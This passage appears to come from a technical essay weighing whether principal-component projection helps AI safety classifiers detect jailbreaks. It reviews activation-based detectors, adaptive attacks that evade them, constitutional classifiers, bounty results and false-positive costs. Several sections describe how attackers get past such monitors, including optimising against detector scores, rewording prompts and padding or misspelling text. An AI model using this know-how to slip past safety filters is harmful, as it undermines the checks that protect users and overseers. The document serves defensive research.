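where the columns of W are the learned patterns, and a logistic classifier turns z into the probability of a jailbreak. Unlike principal components, the patterns need not be perpendicular, and nothing orders them by variance. The result is still a classifier of the form f(Bx), with Wᵀ in place of Uₖᵀ.

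The method separated jailbreaks from harmless prompts well in all eight models that Kadali and Papalexakis tried. *Do Internal Layers of LLMs Reveal Patterns for Jailbreak Detection?* (2025) had used the same approach on a smaller scale, with 240 prompts for one model and 400 for another. In the newer paper, the system also skips a layer while the model writes its answer if the classifier gives that layer a jailbreak probability above 0.7.

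Kadali and Papalexakis tested this on a version of Llama 3.1 whose safety training others had removed. The system stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and left the answers to 94 of 100 harmless prompts intact. Skipping only the attention part of the chosen layers stopped 61 jailbreaks and left 92 of the harmless answers intact. The paper counts garbled answers as stopped jailbreaks and doesn't report how many of the same prompts succeed with every layer in place, so some of the 78 might have failed anyway.

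The test jailbreaks also came from the same collection as the training examples, which makes them easier to detect than a new kind of attack. Nearly all were written by hand. Kadali and Papalexakis leave computer-optimised attacks to future work, and they did not test an attacker who knew about the detector.

### Tests with attackers who know the detector

Detectors that use activations have failed when attackers optimised against them, much as the image detectors did. Zhang and colleagues compared four earlier detectors with their own, Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK), using a separate adaptive attack for each. HiddenDetect, SaP and HSF use activations, and GradSafe uses gradients. The thresholds were meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts.

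| Detector | Adaptive attacks caught, Llama-2 | Adaptive attacks caught, Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 4% | 0% |
| SaP | 0% | 0% |
| HSF | 28% | 0% |
| GradSafe | 12% | 0% |
| MTK | 76% | 85% |

Against an ordinary version of the attack, the four earlier detectors had caught 38% to 83% of attempts, and MTK had caught 95%. The adaptive attacks still got harmful answers in 57% to 92% of cases.

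In each layer, MTK ranks 800 harmless and 800 malicious reference prompts by how close their activations are to those of the new prompt. It records the average rank of the ten nearest harmless prompts and discards the distances. A harmless prompt should have harmless neighbours in every layer. According to Zhang and colleagues, a jailbreak tends to start near malicious prompts and move towards harmless ones in later layers. An outlier detector trained on harmless prompts' average ranks across layers flags prompts whose ranks follow an unusual pattern.

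For this last step, Zhang and colleagues tried three outlier detectors on three kinds of ordinary attack. The detector based on principal components had the lowest average AUROC, 0.814, compared with 0.878 for a one-class support vector machine and 0.938 for an isolation forest, which scores a point by how few random splits are needed to separate it from the rest. The detectors scored rank lists, not activations, but the results give no reason to prefer principal components.

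The adaptive tests also show that putting more weight on evasion makes attacks less useful to the attacker, rather than more distorted. In one series against MTK on Llama-2, it reduced the rate of harmful answers from 75% to 30%, and then to 5% or less. In another series, the detector caught only 29% of attempts at the most extreme setting, but the rate of harmful answers had dropped to 21%.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that at most 19% of attempts in any of these tests both got a harmful answer and escaped detection. They multiplied the success rate by the evasion rate, which is correct only if success and evasion are independent. At one setting, 38% of attempts got a harmful answer and 48% escaped detection, so the share that did both could be anywhere from zero to 38%.

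A ranking has no usable gradient, so the attackers had to approximate MTK, whereas they could optimise directly against the activation-based detectors' scores. The attacks may therefore have had trouble finding prompts that evade MTK even if many exist, as with the image defences that shattered gradients.

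## What lost accuracy costs a safety classifier

Projecting handwritten digits onto 40 principal components reduced a small network's accuracy on unaltered images by 0.76 percentage points and forced attackers to make changes 44% larger. That tradeoff may be acceptable for reading digits, but almost all the traffic a safety classifier checks is harmless, so a small rise in its error rate can cause a very large number of false alarms.

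Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests a day, 100 of them harmful. If projection raises the filter's false positive rate by 0.76 percentage points, the filter flags about 7,600 more harmless requests a day. If projection instead raises its miss rate for harmful requests by the same amount, the filter misses less than one more a day on average. The 0.76 figure comes from MNIST and counts errors of every kind, so this example is only an illustration.

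The extra false alarms also make each alarm less informative. If a share π of requests is harmful, and the filter has a true positive rate T and a false positive rate F, the share of alarms that are correct is

πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

With T at 90% and F at 0.1%, about 8% of alarms are correct. Raising F to 0.86% cuts that to 1%.

### Measuring a filter at a low false positive rate

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a safety filter when few requests are harmful. If 100 requests in a million are harmful, a filter that blocks nothing classifies 99.99% of the million correctly. A filter that catches 90 of the harmful requests and flags 0.1% of the innocent ones scores lower, at about 99.90%.

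AUROC has a related weakness, because it averages over all thresholds, most of which would flag far too many innocent requests. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) measured how much this matters in 12 small open models. The study used 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts to find a single direction in each model's activations that separates the two. One method took the difference between the two class means, and another optimised the direction further. The table compares the two methods' average results with those of four published safety classifiers.

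| Detector | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.998 | 99.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.994 | 93.2% |
| Harm direction, optimised | 0.982 | 79.7% |
| Harm direction, difference of means | 0.975 | 70.6% |
| Latent Guard | 0.959 | 57.6% |
| ShieldGemma | 0.939 | 30.4% |

The two harm directions differ by only 0.007 in AUROC but by 9 percentage points in the share of harmful prompts they detect. A projection that barely lowers AUROC or accuracy could therefore still make a classifier miss many more harmful prompts at the threshold a defender would use.

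Even a 1% false positive rate would mean 10,000 false alarms a day in the example above, but lower rates are hard to measure. Llorente-Saguer's test set had 750 harmless prompts, so the 1% threshold depends on the seven or eight highest-scoring ones. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues considered results at a single false positive rate too noisy, so in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* they averaged the true positive rate over false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, on a logarithmic scale that gives the low rates more weight.

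A defender also has to measure the false positive rate on the kind of traffic the classifier will see in use. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that a threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another. On an independent prompt set, its classifiers flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

### What deployed filters tolerate

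A developer who ignores false positives can build a very robust filter. For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most questions in a dangerous field. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody submitted a jailbreak that got all ten target questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical.

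A revised version, built to block information on chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and increased compute by 23.7%. The guarded model resisted over 95% of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. The human attackers never faced this version, so their failure against the prototype is weak evidence that the revised version would resist them.

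*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares four later systems. The first is a rebuilt version of the 2025 design. The second reads each reply together with its prompt. The third adds a first-stage classifier that needs less compute, so that the larger one checks only what the first flags. The fourth replaces that first classifier with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the guarded model's activations. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system then averages the two scores. A jailbreak counts as serious here if it got substantial answers to more than five of eight target questions.

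| System | Computing cost | Serious jailbreaks found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Prompt and reply together | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Reading the prompt and reply together roughly halved both the refusal rate and the rate at which attackers found serious jailbreaks. This improved both accuracy and robustness but required more computation. The counts of discoveries are too small to rank the last three systems. At the two-stage system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 discoveries on average, so finding only one against the last system is no evidence that it is stronger. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for either of the last two systems, but outside specialists found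 some for the two-stage system with substantial effort and automated tools.

A filter with a 0.05% refusal rate would refuse about 500 of the million daily requests. Another 7,600 refusals would make the total about 16 times as large.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind describe probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They choose the threshold by minimising a weighted average of error rates. The weights are 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. If 100 in every million requests are harmful, these weights make one missed attack as bad as about 1,000 false alarms on ordinary requests.

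Under this rule, a rise of 0.76 points in false alarms on ordinary traffic is worthwhile only if it reduces missed attacks by more than 7.6 points. Projection easily met that condition on the small MNIST network at a fixed distortion, but attackers could cancel the gain by making changes 44% larger. Projection is therefore worthwhile only if something limits the size of attackers' changes, and people who write prompts face no such limit.

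The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts, and it missed 8.6% of plainly worded attacks and 42% of attacks that a language model had reworded. Another probe missed only 4% of the reworded attacks, but it flagged 44% of ordinary long prompts. The rewording did not use feedback from the probes, so an attacker who adapted to them might evade them more often. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

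#### When a false alarm costs less

The tolerable rate also depends on what happens to a flagged request. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that cover cybersecurity and most of biology and chemistry. Flagged requests go to a less capable model instead of being refused. Anthropic accepted that this would happen in up to 5% of sessions. That figure can't be compared directly with 0.05% of requests, since a session can contain many requests and these classifiers cover more topics. Even the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. An external bounty programme found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one.

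Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses the term "safety margin" for deliberately blocking requests that are probably harmless. With this margin, an attacker who gets slightly past the classifier reaches only requests that would have done little harm. After researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more routine coding requests. Like projection, a safety margin trades accuracy for robustness, but the developer chooses which harmless requests to block.

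A developer can later reduce how often its safety classifiers intervene. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that more detailed rules and retraining had cut the number of switches on biology questions by about 85%. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the cybersecurity safeguards intervene about 60% less often per coding session, partly because the company now allows the model to look for software vulnerabilities. Testers found no jailbreak of critical severity. A classifier behind a projection has less room to improve in this way, because retraining cannot restore the information the projection removes.

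### Whether the dropped directions carry evidence of harm

Projection would be worth the lost accuracy in a text filter if the directions it drops carried little evidence of harm, if attackers relied on those directions, and if no other defence gave more protection for the same loss.

Rare harmful requests may well differ from ordinary ones in exactly the directions that projection drops. As with the few triggered prompts described earlier, a rare group adds little variance along the line between its mean and the mean of the rest. If the two means are a distance m apart and 100 requests in a million are harmful, the gap adds only 0.0001m². If ordinary requests hardly vary along that line, the principal subspace will include it only if this amount reaches λₖ, the variance of the last component kept:

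m ≥ 100 √λₖ

Projection would remove a gap ten times as large as √λₖ, even though such a gap would separate the classes almost perfectly. The defender can instead compute the components from equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, which lowers the requirement for keeping the gap to m ≥ 2√λₖ. But this works only for kinds of harm the defender already has examples of.

In Llorente-Saguer's models, the harm direction lay on average 82° from the first principal component of harmless prompts, so about 2% of its squared length lies along that component. For a random direction in 1,000 dimensions, the figure would be about 0.1%, so the overlap is very small but greater than chance. The study did not examine later components, so it does not show how much of the harm direction a projection onto 64 or 512 components would keep.

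Much of a detector's performance can depend on one direction. Llorente-Saguer removed the harm direction from the activations of four models and fitted a new one to what was left. AUROC fell to 0.60 on average, and to nearly 0.5 in two of the models. This is a worst case, because the direction to remove was chosen using the labels. The result also depends on how the detector reads the activations. The main method took the largest value of each activation across the prompt, but a detector that used only the last token still had an AUROC of 0.78 after the same procedure.

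The hate-speech classifiers described earlier lost at most 1.4 points of accuracy with 64 components, which is some evidence in projection's favour, but nobody reported how many hateful comments they caught at a low false positive rate. There is also evidence against projection from Anthropic's probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which let more attacks through when it read only some of the model's layers than when it read all of them. Dropping layers is not the same as dropping low-variance directions, but the result suggests that evidence of harm is spread widely enough for discarded activations to matter.

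### Whether attackers depend on those directions

Some attacks on image networks use low-variance directions, but attackers who know about the projection can use high-variance ones instead. With text, even attackers who don't know about it may not need low-variance directions. The reworded attacks that Google DeepMind's probe often missed were in fluent prose, so they presumably differ from the originals in many of the ways that ordinary prompts differ from one another.

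Projection might fail even against crude tricks, such as those spammers use against a filter that counts how often each word occurs. A spammer who misspells a common spam word lowers that word's count and raises the count of a rare string. Projection would remove most of the rare string's count, but it would not restore the original word's count. Padding a message with innocent words changes the counts of common words, which vary a lot between messages, so projection would probably keep most of that change too.

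### Other uses of the same loss

The earlier example with two features allows a comparison at equal cost. Call the class with mean (2, 0.1) harmful. Projection raises the false positive rate from 0.2% to 2.3% and the change an attacker needs at the class mean from 0.20 to 2.0. A defender could instead reach the same false positive rate with a safety margin, by keeping the original classifier and moving its threshold. Harmless inputs have an average score of −8 with a standard deviation of 2.83, so the threshold moves from 0 to about −2.3. The attacker then needs a change of

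(8 + 2.3) / 40.05 ≈ 0.26

In this example, projection gives far more protection against small changes, but the safety margin misses about 0.01% of unaltered harmful inputs, compared with 2.3% for projection. Catching unaltered inputs is likely to matter more for a text filter, because its attackers don't have to keep their changes small.

Adversarial training offers more choice than either. Ideally, it produces the best robust classifier described with the same example, which gives up the second feature only if the attacker is strong enough to make that feature useless. If the attacker can change each feature by 0.05, this classifier has an error of 0.36%, and evading it requires a Euclidean change of 0.29, which already exceeds the safety margin.

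In practice, adversarial training can fall short of this ideal, and it takes a lot of computation. Running a 40-step attack on every training example adds about 40 gradient computations each time an example is used, whereas projection adds one matrix multiplication. Nobody appears to have compared the two methods on a safety classifier at the same loss of accuracy.

For text, the nearest equivalent is to train the filter on attempted jailbreaks. Anthropic did this for *Constitutional Classifiers*, using a language model to write new attempts and to translate or rephrase existing examples. At a fixed false positive rate, the filters generally caught more attacks when Anthropic used more training data, more kinds of rewording or a larger classifier. These gains take more computation but don't add false positives, so it is hard to justify giving up accuracy for projection.

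#### Projection as one layer

Projection could still help against oblivious attackers, as it did on the linear MNIST classifier, and many attackers may only reuse methods they found elsewhere. But anyone who can submit requests and see which the filter blocks can start to adapt, so a defender cannot count on this protection for long.

A projected classifier could also serve as the cheap first stage of a layered system. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the cost of two stages as

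cost of the first stage + f × cost of the second stage

where f is the share of harmless requests that the first stage passes on. If the first stage costs 0.1% as much as the guarded model, the second costs as much as that model, and f is 5%, the total is 5.1% of the model's cost instead of 100%.

At the first stage, false alarms add computation instead of causing refusals. If that stage normally sends 55,000 of a million requests (5.5%) to the second stage, 7,600 more false alarms increase the second stage's work by 14%. Missed attacks are a greater danger, because the second stage never checks a request that the first stage clears. Cunningham and colleagues warn that even a slightly weaker first stage could give attackers a significant advantage.

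A defender can reduce this danger by running the ordinary and projected classifiers side by side and sending any request that either one flags to the second stage. In the two-feature example, an attacker would need to fool both, which takes a change of about 2.0, as with projection alone. The pair would miss at most 0.2% of unaltered harmful inputs and send on at most 2.5% of harmless ones.

Text filters may gain less from pairing a projected classifier with an ordinary one. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, adding a probe to a separate classifier helped more than adding a second separate classifier, apparently because the probe's scores were less correlated with the first classifier's. A projected classifier uses only part of the information available to the ordinary one, so the two may often miss the same attacks.
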